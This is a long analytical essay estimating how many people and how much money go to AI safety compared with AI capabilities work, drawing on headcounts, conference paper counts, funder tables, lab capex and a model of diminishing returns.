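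Estimates that capabilities workers outnumber safety workers by thousands to one include engineers who have nothing to do with frontier models. The 4 to 1 ratio compares the broadest safety count in the table, which includes university and government staff, with the staff of only four companies. The top row is the most relevant to the race between safety research and the development of the most capable systems, though it includes salespeople and leaves out Meta and the Chinese developers. If half of the 11,000 work on developing models, the ratio in the first column falls from 18 to 1 to about 9 to 1.

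### Which side is growing faster

McAleese fitted curves to his data for 2010 to 2025. On an exponential curve, the number of technical safety organisations grew by 24% a year and the number of technical FTEs by 21%. For non-technical work, he gave a rate of about 30% a year for both organisations and FTEs, but this comes from a straight line. A straight line adds the same number every year, so the percentage increase falls as the field gets larger, and no single rate describes the whole period.

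By his counts, technical FTEs grew from 300 to 600 in three years, or 26% a year, and non-technical FTEs grew from 100 to 500, or 71% a year. But some of the increase comes from a longer list of organisations. His non-technical table adds up to 489 FTEs, and 294 of these are at organisations that already existed in 2022, when he counted only about 100 people. Some of those organisations have hired since then, but it is hard to believe that hiring accounts for all of the difference.

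One can instead apply the 2025 method to 2022 by assuming that every organisation that existed then had as many staff as it has now. Non-technical staff then grow from 294 to 489, or about 18% a year, and technical staff from 386 (including three groups that have since closed) to 604, or about 16% a year. Both rates are too low because they ignore hiring at organisations that already existed in 2022. The true rates are probably between these and the rates from the two counts, or 16–26% for technical work and 18–71% for non-technical work.

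Some separate evidence suggests that governance research has grown quickly. McAleese found 45 researchers using the label "AI governance" on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. But the label may have become more fashionable, and people already working on the subject could have added it.

The laboratories have grown faster than technical safety work plausibly has. According to *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, the number of employees was growing by a factor of 2 a year at OpenAI, 2.4 at Anthropic and 1.4 at DeepMind. These rates overstate the growth in capabilities research, because a growing share of the hiring is for sales. Denain and Hutcheson found that sales-related jobs had risen in a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. A reader of McAleese's post estimated that the capabilities field as a whole was growing by 30–40% a year.

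Even at 40% a year, the laboratories would be growing much faster than the safety field, which is growing at 21%. If both rates continued for three years, the safety field would grow by 77%, but an 18-to-1 ratio of laboratory staff to safety staff would become about 28 to 1.

Technical safety work may be growing faster than academic AI research as a whole, though more slowly than the AI companies. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, or about 10% a year, according to Stanford HAI. That figure covers only new PhDs, and the number of working researchers could be rising faster or more slowly.

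Headcounts leave out the growing share of work done by AI systems. An October 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. If the agents do useful work, capabilities labour at OpenAI has been growing much faster than its staff. Safety researchers use agents too, and Epoch's figure doesn't separate their use from that of other OpenAI researchers, but the side that can afford more computing will benefit more.

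### Comparison with other fields

80,000 Hours compares the AI safety field with the Nature Conservancy, one of many organisations working on environmental protection. The Nature Conservancy has about three times as many staff as the whole AI safety field by McAleese's count, and about the same number by the estimate 80,000 Hours prefers. Environmental protection as a whole therefore employs far more people than AI safety on either estimate.

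This comparison shows that AI safety is small beside a well-established cause, but not that the field is too small. A conservation charity, for example, needs people to look after land, while most technical safety work is research that needs no such workforce. When one reader compared McAleese's numbers with employment in climate change work, another similarly pointed out that most of the jobs governments count as green are not research jobs.

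McAleese preferred to compare AI safety with large technical projects. He gave rough figures of 3,000 researchers at about 20 major centres for the Human Genome Project, 2,000 researchers for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and 400,000 people for the Apollo programme. The numbers came from ChatGPT with web search, so they only indicate the order of magnitude. From the genome project, the vaccine and similar cases, he concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. A reader replied that this might be true, but having too few people on AI safety would be much worse than having too many.

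A field of a few thousand people looks small compared with the Nature Conservancy and about the right size compared with the genome project. But the size of the genome project is a poor guide to how many researchers are needed to work on power-seeking AI, because they still disagree about what would count as a solution, whereas the people sequencing the genome knew what a finished sequence would look like.

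## How much published research concerns safety

Counting papers picks up safety researchers whose university or employer has no connection with the AI safety field. A headcount can miss them because it depends on knowing which organisations to look at. In 2026 a small team counted the AI safety papers among all those accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. They found 2,328 out of 55,794, or 4.2%, and published the results on LessWrong as *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*

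A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each paper's title and abstract and assigned the paper to one of four classes: AI safety (meaning frontier systems and misalignment), truthfulness and reliability (including explainability), ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. A paper on racial bias in lending software would therefore not count as safety. Each safety paper was then assigned to one of 17 subfields and scored on a seven-point scale for how central safety was to it. The safety class is close to the broad definition of safety work, though it contains very little policy research.

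| Year | Safety share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The three conferences have had similar shares of safety papers, so leaving out NeurIPS probably makes little difference to the 8.3%, but it does make the growth in the number of safety papers look too slow. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of papers at ten venues, found about 7,000 papers at ICLR and ICML in 2025. If 6.1% of those were about safety, the two conferences had about 430 safety papers that year and more than twice as many in 2026. The study's totals for the three conferences match the table's exactly in 2020, 2022 and 2023 and almost exactly in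 2024 and 2025, but its total for 2021 is about 300 papers lower.

An independent count gives a similar overall share. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check the matches. This left 2,874 papers that matched only safety terms, or 2.8% of the total. Their data stop before the 2025 editions of ICML and NeurIPS. The three-conference count gives about 2.5% over roughly the same period.

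Research on the harms of AI in general has grown much more slowly. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, papers on "responsible AI" at leading conferences rose 29%, from 992 in 2023 to 1,278 in 2024. Safety papers at the three conferences nearly quadrupled over the same period. Some of that jump may come from researchers applying the same concerns to new systems. Adversarial robustness was the largest safety subfield in 2020–2022, and someone who used to make images that fool classifiers could easily start jailbreaking chatbots.

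### A narrow count

Most of the 2,328 papers are not about power-seeking. Six of the 17 subfields come closest to it:

- scalable oversight, with 164 papers
- evaluations of dangerous capabilities, with 55
- monitoring, which means watching a system for signs of bad behaviour, with 53
- scheming and deception, with 34
- control, with 9
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them, with 5.

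Together they have 320 papers, which is 14% of the safety papers and 0.6% of all papers the conferences accepted.

Which subfields to include is a matter of judgement. Scalable oversight makes up half the total, and some of it may be about getting good training data for difficult tasks rather than overseeing systems that resist oversight. Without it, the count falls to 156 papers, or 0.3%. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities can also be about misuse. Adding the 27 papers on agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act, would still give a share that rounds to 0.6%.

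Interpretability and alignment training matter far more, because they are the two largest subfields, with 657 and 457 papers.

| Subfields counted | Papers | Share of 55,794 |
|---|---|---|
| The six closest to power-seeking | 320 | 0.6% |
| The six and alignment training | 777 | 1.4% |
| The six and interpretability | 977 | 1.8% |
| The six and both | 1,434 | 2.6% |
| All 17 | 2,328 | 4.2% |

Some papers on interpretability and alignment training clearly belong in a narrow count. Each paper has only one subfield, so a paper that looks inside a model for signs of lying could be under interpretability and missing from the 320. But counting all 1,114 papers in these two subfields seems much too generous, because they are also where safety is hardest to separate from ordinary product improvement, as with RLHF. If a quarter of them were about unintended goals, which is only a guess, the narrow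 count would be about 600 papers, or 1.1%.

These percentages cover eight years, and the current ones are higher. If the mix of subfields in 2026 matched the eight-year average, these six subfields made up about 1.1% of papers that year, or roughly 140 papers at two conferences. The average mix should be close to the 2026 mix, since 91% of the safety papers date from 2024 or later. The 1.1% estimate may be slightly low, because conferences had very few papers on scheming, monitoring and dangerous-capability evaluations in the early years.

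Nine papers on control in eight years is very few, but it doesn't mean that hardly anyone works on control, because much safety research appears only in workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts. The team that did the count says it shows how safety enters mainstream AI research, not how large the safety field is.

### Who writes the papers

In a second analysis, the team searched the full text of the safety papers for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or just a mention. About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a confirmed link to something on the list.

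In 2019 that was true of 5 of 9 safety papers. In 2026 it was true of 150 of the 954 whose text the team could retrieve, or 16%. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* describes the share as "slightly shrinking", which seems too mild. Across all earlier years, about 450 of 1,350 papers were linked, or a third, so the 2026 share is about half the earlier average. The team thinks it missed around 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%.

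The most productive organisations each led only a few dozen papers. MATS, a fellowship programme, led 48, the Montreal institute Mila 46 and Google DeepMind 42, though Mila's figure is probably inflated because the classifier credited papers to it too readily. The companies collaborate on papers more often than they lead them. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Only 120 papers, about 5% of the total, acknowledge Open Philanthropy, though it is by far the most frequently acknowledged charitable funder.

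So in 2026 about 800 safety papers came from people with no visible connection to the organised safety field. A headcount built from a list of organisations will miss most of these people unless it includes their research groups. This supports the suspicion that McAleese's 604 technical FTEs are an undercount. It also helps explain why the number of safety papers rose about 170% a year from 2023 to 2025, compared with his figure of 21% a year for technical staff.

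This doesn't show that thousands of full-time researchers are missing from McAleese's count. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors whose papers were all on safety, but 87% of them had written just one paper in the dataset. Many were presumably students or collaborators who worked on a single safety project. If each of the 800 unlinked papers took between half a year and a year of one person's full-time work, together they would represent 400 to 800 FTEs, and McAleese's technical total would rise to between 1,000 and 1,400. Adding his 500 non-technical staff gives 1,500 to 1,900, still well short of 3,000. This rough illustration counts some people twice, because McAleese did list a number of university groups, and it leaves out everyone whose papers the conferences rejected or who submitted only to NeurIPS.

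The published results also do not show which subfields the outsiders work in. If they mostly study jailbreaks and robustness, they add a lot to the broad count but little to the narrow one. The team concluded that making these researchers' work more relevant may now be more useful than increasing the number of papers.

### The Georgetown estimate

Before 2026, the most commonly cited figure for safety's share of AI research was 2%. It comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, and Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* first reported it in April 2024. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 safety articles were published between 2017 and 2022. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an ETO update with another year of data, raised the estimate to about 45,000 for 2018–2023. The annual number of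 safety articles grew by 312% over that period, but their share stayed at about 2% because the rest of AI research grew too.

ETO's definition, set out in *How we define AI safety*, is close to the widest one. It covers research on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes explainability, biased data and robustness to noisy inputs as well as alignment, but excludes most policy research and most work on privacy. Prominent clusters of papers in the first analysis concerned data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias, so the 2% is not an estimate of work on power-seeking, although people sometimes use it as one.

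The newest data, which cover 2019 to 2024, imply a higher share. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with an American author, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. ETO's figures for all AI research imply about 1.85 million articles over the same years, so safety would be about 3% of AI research. The share is about 4.5% for articles with American authors and 1.5% for those with Chinese authors.

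The 2% and 3% figures are not comparable, because ETO must have changed its data or methods between the two editions. In the previous edition, about 13,500 of the 45,000 safety articles (30%) had American authors. The new edition has fewer American articles, even though it covers a later six-year period in which American output grew. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions better records of authors' affiliations and a new classification of research fields.

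ETO uses a wider definition of safety research than the recent conference figures do, but its share is lower, mainly because it is measured against a much larger body of work, including nearly 200,000 AI articles about medicine. Conference papers are closer to the research that produces general-purpose models, so the conference percentages are more useful for comparing safety with capabilities.

### Errors and missing work

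Classifier error affects all of these counts. ETO's *Documentation* reports that, in a test, 73% of the articles its classifier labelled as safety were labelled correctly, and that the classifier found 80% of the safety articles. The two errors nearly cancel, leaving the count about 9% too high. But the test sample included papers from safety-related conferences and workshops. Safety articles are rare in the AI literature as a whole, so a larger share of the safety labels there could be wrong. People also disagree about which articles count as safety research. When ETO had two people label the same 256 articles, they agreed on 75% of them.

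The 2026 conference count includes its full instructions and the language model's reasons for each paper, but not a comparable error rate. If the model wrongly labelled just 1% of the non-safety papers in 2026 as safety, about 110 of the 999 papers it counted would be errors. The narrow count is even more sensitive to such errors because several of its subfields have only a few dozen papers.

A citation search gives some idea of what the three conferences leave out. A newcomer to the field who writes as Corm describes one in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*. Corm started with about 350 known safety papers, collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and kept the ones that Anthropic's model Claude confidently classified as safety papers. The resulting database has close to 4,000 papers, compared with about 2,300 at the three conferences since 2020. It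 still leaves out most blog posts. Arb Research reviews both papers and blog posts on technical safety, but says that it too mostly finds "legible work on legible problems".

Unpublished capabilities research biases the estimate in the other direction. Stanford HAI reports that the most capable systems are the least transparent and that developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. Companies have commercial reasons to keep better training methods secret, while publishing safety results can help their reputations. Safety's share of published papers therefore probably overstates its share of the work at these companies. Counting the companies' own publications does not solve this, and it is easy to get wrong. A commenter on Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that its count had probably missed safety posts that Anthropic puts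 on a separate website.

These counts are weak evidence of the papers' quality. In ETO's data up to 2023, safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, but citations measure attention from other researchers rather than whether a paper reduced a risk. Corm thought that most of the papers in the database were not substantive and blamed academic careers, which reward novelty and citations, though this is one newcomer's impression. The team behind the conference count wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judge this poorly and that even people's judgements can contradict each other.

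## How much money goes to each side

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest charitable funder of AI safety and the one thanked most often in safety papers. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its grantmaking in those areas reported commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training programmes, events and other ways of bringing people into the field). In September 2026, Coefficient Giving was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year. It had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

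A few very large grants account for much of the increase. Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. This is its largest AI safety grant so far, and nearly as much as it committed to all AI safety work in 2024. Coefficient's grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies AI control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Coefficient gave the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

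The $1 billion is a commitment that may be paid out over several years. Some of it will pay for work in 2027 and 2028, so it is not the amount safety organisations will spend in 2026. Redwood's grant comes to about $35 million a year and Epoch's to about $23 million.

The figures use the broad definition of safety, and Coefficient does not give a separate amount for power-seeking. Of the named grantees, Resolution and Redwood do the work closest to power-seeking, and together they would get $230 million, or about 23% of $1 billion. In the count of conference papers, the six subfields closest to power-seeking had 14% of the safety papers, so the new money may be more concentrated on power-seeking than the published research is.

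### The other funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders, with figures as of 1 November 2026. Manifund, which runs a website where donors fund charitable projects, is one of the smaller funders on the list. The last column of the table gives the basis for each 2026 figure.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
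| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Money it plans to "mobilize" by December |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Grants from its main round |
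| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Grants up to 1 November, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | $10M | Part of €50M over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Donations up to 1 November, extended to a full year |
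| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Money left in the fund it replaced |
| **Total** | **$566M** | **$1,852M** | |

The totals are about $0.57 billion for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient provides 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Its main donor, Moskovitz, is also paying for $29 million of the grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is paying for $34 million. The field could therefore lose much of its income if one or two people changed their minds.

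Several of the larger entries are less reliable than they look. The $409 million for Coefficient in 2025 is $58 million more than Coefficient's own figure of $351 million. Manifund got the higher figure by adding up two public lists of grants, one of $324 million for work on transformative AI and one of $85 million for opportunities across global catastrophic risks. Some grants on the second list may have little to do with AI. Coefficient's figure seems to leave out its policy grants, but it probably includes grants missing from the public lists. Using Coefficient's figure lowers the 2025 total to $508 million.

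The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". By November it had not published a list of the grants. Its programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so much of the money may go to problems other than power-seeking. Manifund's $250 million figure is based on the assumption that more grants will follow before the end of the year.

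Longview, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million to AI work in 2025. A hiring page that gave its target for 2026 as $200 million is no longer online, and in a later job advertisement Longview said only that its total across all causes would be "substantially bigger" than in 2025. Macroscopic plans to give at most $100 million across all its causes, including animal welfare. Astralis had raised, though not necessarily granted, more than $60 million by August, and it aims to grant $100 million in 2027.

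A more cautious total for 2026 would count only $130 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $60 million from Astralis, and would hold Longview and Macroscopic at their 2025 levels. These changes remove $370 million. Some money also appears twice, because Coefficient supports BlueDot, which makes its own grants, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund gives partly through Manifund. Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to change the overall picture. Removing Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund entirely would subtract only another $68 million. That would leave about $1.4 billion, still two and a half times the 2025 figure.

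Other estimates for 2026 now look too low. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main round but recommended $63 million, although it has since lowered some of the amounts slightly. The organisers of Lightcone Commons had expected a first round of $15 million to $25 million and now expect $45 million.

The list also has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which granted more than $30 million in its first 18 months. It omits many small donors and the Future of Life Institute, which made about $7 million of grants in 2025. Manifund's separate database, Trace, covers more than 800 funders and about $3.5 billion in grants since 2007. The $1.85 billion expected for 2026 is equal to more than half that amount.

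### Government money

Governments pay for safety work mainly through their own institutes. The British government put an initial £100 million into the 2023 taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million (about $35 million) for outside researchers. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and two funders in the table, Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund. Adding the whole fund to the charitable total would therefore count some money twice, and the overlap can't be subtracted because nobody has published how much each backer gave.

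In the United States, Congress allotted up to $10 million in 2024 to the AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre works with two federal research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, on a programme called AI Forge. The programme pays universities to study interpretability, control, robustness and assurance, with awards of about $1.5 million over one year. The only guide to the European AI Office's cost is a rough one. McAleese counted 50 people there, who would cost $10 million a year at an assumed $200,000 each, though not all of that would go to work on catastrophic risks.

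Published totals for government spending on AI are much larger, but they cover AI in general, including hospital software and military systems, so they can't be assigned entirely to either side. Stanford HAI counted $20.4 billion in American public contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. Britain committed $454 million in 2024.

Government spending on safety is probably small compared with the charitable total. If all governments together spent $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, which is only a guess, that would add 18% to the 2025 total and 5% to the 2026 total.

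### Spending inside the laboratories

OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power to the Superalignment team was generous, but smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, for use over four years. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, the promised amount would have equalled 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three.

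According to Fortune's sources, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors, even though the team never came close to using the 20% it was promised. The 20% figure therefore doesn't show what OpenAI spends on safety now, and the broken promise is a reason to give little weight to others like it until someone can check them.

Glass.ai found 373 safety staff at four laboratories, which allows a rough estimate of what those companies spend on safety. If each person cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, they would spend $373 million a year. At $500,000 each the total would be about $187 million, and at $3 million about $1.1 billion. These costs per person are assumptions, and computing is the hardest part to guess, because one researcher with a large computing allocation can cost more than a whole team without one.

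Under the middle assumption, the laboratories' internal spending on safety was about two thirds as large as all the charitable funding on Manifund's list for 2025. Leaving it out considerably understates safety funding. But Glass.ai used nearly the widest definition of safety, so much of this spending would not be included in the narrow count.

AI companies also fund outside safety research. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia committed computing "valued at $250 million" over five years, or about $50 million a year, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Mercor, which sells training data, announced a $5 million fund. Google DeepMind joined Schmidt Sciences, the British research agency ARIA and others in a call offering up to $10 million in total for research on the safety of interacting AI systems. Manifund's totals exclude the Nvidia and Mercor money.

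Grantees that take money from companies may be less independent, especially in policy work, where they may want to argue for rules that would cost their funder money. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient has a related problem because it invests in some for-profit AI companies. It said in October 2026 that by default it would donate its shares in them to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect.

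### What the capabilities side spends

The largest figure for capabilities is capital expenditure (capex), which is what companies spend on long-lived assets. For the largest technology companies, these assets are now mostly data centres and chips. After the companies' first-quarter results, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) put the total at about $410 billion in 2025 and $725 billion planned for 2026. In July, Fortune reported that Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its plan to $195–205 billion. In October, *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) put the plans of four American companies at roughly $733 billion.

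Capex is a poor measure of research spending, because paying customers use much of the computing it buys. Benaich put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in late summer 2026 at $105 billion. Some of the capex is also unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses. But capex leaves out salaries, and the four companies do not include xAI, the Chinese developers or specialist data-centre firms such as CoreWeave.

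A second measure is private investment in AI companies, which Stanford HAI puts at $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that this is 23 times as much as in China, which implies about $12 billion there. This money goes to companies that use AI for any purpose, including firms that build customer-service tools on someone else's model.

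Investment figures also vary a lot by source. According to Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), AI companies raised $226 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025. That comparison cannot be true under Stanford HAI's definition, since American investment alone exceeded $226 billion in 2025. More than half of the quarter's total came from a single $122 billion round for OpenAI, so multiplying the total by four would give a poor forecast for the year.

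The third measure is what laboratories spend on their own research, which is the closest measure to capabilities work in the narrow sense. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, a rate of $13.4 billion a year. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion for research and training, with most of the rest going to running models for users. These figures cover only one company, and Google and Meta do not separate their frontier research from the rest of their business.

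The three measures overlap, so adding them together would count some money more than once. For example, when an investor gives money to OpenAI, OpenAI may use it to rent computing from Microsoft, which builds a data centre to supply it. The same dollar can then appear as private investment, research spending and, in effect, capex.

### The ratios

Using Manifund's totals, the ratio of safety funding to capex is about 1 to 720 for 2025 and about 1 to 390 for 2026, or about 1 to 400 for 2026 with Benaich's figure of $733 billion. Safety funding grows by a factor of 3.3 between the two years, compared with 1.8 for capex. But the gap still widens from $409 billion to $723 billion, because the companies are adding about $245 of capex for every dollar that safety funders add.

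Private American investment was about 500 times the charitable total, but the ratio is much smaller for research spending. If OpenAI kept up its first-half pace, its research in 2025 cost about 24 times what Manifund's funders gave that year. Including $373 million of safety work inside the laboratories lowers the ratio to about 14 to 1. If all the frontier laboratories together spent four times as much on research as OpenAI alone, which is a guess, the ratio would rise to about 57 to 1.

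The next table shows how the capex ratio (dollars of capex per dollar of safety funding) changes as we vary one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's totals | 720 | 390 |
| Coefficient's own figure for 2025 | 810 | 390 |
| Cautious total of $1.4 billion for 2026 | 720 | 510 |
| Coefficient pays half of each commitment a year later | 980 | 470 |
| Adding $373 million a year for safety work inside laboratories | 440 | 330 |
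| Only a tenth of capex serves the development of new models | 72 | 39 |

The ratio falls between 2025 and 2026 in every row, so the decline is fairly certain, provided that Coefficient comes close to its $1 billion. The size of the ratio is not at all certain. It depends more on the share of capex that counts as capabilities work than on every doubtful entry in Manifund's list, and the companies do not publish that share.

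Counting only work on power-seeking widens the gap. If that work gets 14% of the charitable money, matching its six subfields' share of safety papers, it got about $79 million in 2025 and will get about $260 million in 2026. Capex would be about 5,200 times as large in 2025 and 2,800 times as large in 2026. The grants to Resolution and Redwood suggest that the true share for 2026 is higher than 14%.

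These ratios don't affect the neglectedness score, which depends on how much is already spent on the problem. On the 80,000 Hours scale, Hilton's $50 million for 2020 scored about 6.6, while $566 million would score about 4.5 and $1.85 billion about 3.5. An extra $1 million would have increased the 2020 total by 2%, but would increase the 2026 total of $1.85 billion by 0.05%. Hilton probably used a narrower definition, so the real fall in neglectedness is smaller, but it is still likely to be large, and the comparison with capex alone doesn't show it.

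### Two well-known comparisons

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich and his firm Air Street Capital, published a widely repeated comparison in October 2025. Its launch essay (Air Street Press, 2025) put the combined 2025 spending of "all 11 major US safety orgs" at $133 million, "less than frontier labs burn in a day". The essay does not name the eleven organisations or explain the daily figure. A summary of Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report 2025* (2025) gives a slightly different version, comparing safety spending with what the leading laboratories collectively spend in a day.

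The laboratories would need to spend $48.5 billion a year to reach $133 million a day. Capital expenditure by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta was far higher, at $410 billion a year, or $1.1 billion a day. But most of the $410 billion was for construction, and few people would count all of Amazon's construction as spending by a frontier laboratory.

The comparison is harder to support with the laboratories' own spending. OpenAI spent about $37 million a day on research in the first half of 2025, so it took between three and four days to spend $133 million. "Burn" usually means the cash a company loses after counting its income. The Information put OpenAI's burn for those six months at $2.5 billion, or about $14 million a day, and at that rate it took nearly ten days to burn $133 million. All the laboratories together may well have spent $48.5 billion in 2025, or $133 million a day, counting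 salaries, research and the cost of serving customers, but they are much less likely to have burned that much.

The $133 million is also a small part of spending on safety. It covers eleven American organisations and leaves out universities, government institutes, safety teams inside companies and everyone in other countries. It is less than a quarter of what Manifund's funders gave in 2025. The comparison is fair for independent American organisations, but people who quote the figure as the budget of AI safety make the field look much smaller than it was.

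The comparison has no obvious update. *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025) omits it when summarising that edition's safety findings, and the launch essay for the 2026 edition covers incidents and pauses at the laboratories rather than budgets. The 2025 figure of $133 million is also out of date, since the grant to Resolution alone is larger. A clearly defined version for 2026 would be that thirteen safety funders expect to give $1.85 billion over the year, slightly less than the $2 billion that four technology companies plan to invest on an average day.

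The other comparison is a 10,000 to 1 ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending, which people attribute to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. It comes without a year or a definition of either side, so it is not a precise estimate. With capex of $410 billion in 2025, the ratio implies $41 million in safety funding, and Longview alone directed more than that. For 2026 it implies about $73 million, less than half of the grant to Resolution. For the broad count, the ratio is now more than ten times too high.

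A ratio of 10,000 to 1 was closer to the truth a few years ago. Hilton's highest estimate for capabilities spending, $340 billion, was 6,800 times his estimate of $50 million for safety in 2020. The ratio can also be near 10,000 to 1 if only part of safety spending is counted. The $10 million that Congress allotted to the American institute in 2024 is one ten-thousandth of $100 billion, and the four companies invested more than $100 billion in every recent year.

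## What a small field implies about the value of extra work

Even after the growth of 2025 and 2026, few people work on AI safety. It is tempting to conclude at once that one more person would do a lot of good, but the conclusion needs several premises besides the headcount:

1. People take the best opportunities first, so each extra unit of work adds less than the one before.
2. The field is small for the size of its problem, and not just smaller than other fields.
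3. It is small because others overlook the problem or don't value it, and not because nobody can make progress.
4. Others will not soon do the same work anyway.
5. The extra person can do work that the field lacks.

Even then the conclusion is only comparative: one more person does more good than the same person would do if the field were larger.

### Logarithmic returns

The usual model of diminishing returns makes progress grow with the logarithm of resources. If R is the work done on a problem and k is a constant that measures tractability, then

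progress = k × ln(R) + constant, and marginal value = k/R.

Every doubling of R brings the same amount of progress, so the next unit of work is worth half as much in a field twice the size. Cotton-Barratt named this the law of logarithmic returns, using "law" loosely, as in "Moore's law".

His theoretical case starts with a field of many separate problems. Their difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude, and the hard ones bring no more benefit on average than the easy ones. Suppose ten problems take about 1 year of work each, ten take 10 years each and ten take 100 years each. The three groups then take 10, 100 and 1,000 years in total. Solving any of the groups does the same amount of good, but each takes ten times as much work as the one before.

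Cotton-Barratt got roughly logarithmic returns both when people always pick the problem with the best ratio of benefit to cost and when they know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once. The fit is approximate. In one model with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, doubling undirected work from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.4, while exactly logarithmic returns would cut it by a factor of 2. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9.

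There is some evidence for logarithmic returns from real fields. New drugs have reached the American market at a roughly steady rate while the resources going into them grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict, though Cotton-Barratt admits there may be other causes. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported the same pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries. According to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, global health interventions differ so much in cost-effectiveness that a funder who starts with the best will see returns fall. This supports diminishing returns, but not specifically logarithmic ones.

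The model is least reliable at the start of a field. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. Under the square-root relation, the value of adding one more person falls more slowly as the field grows than it does under the logarithmic one.

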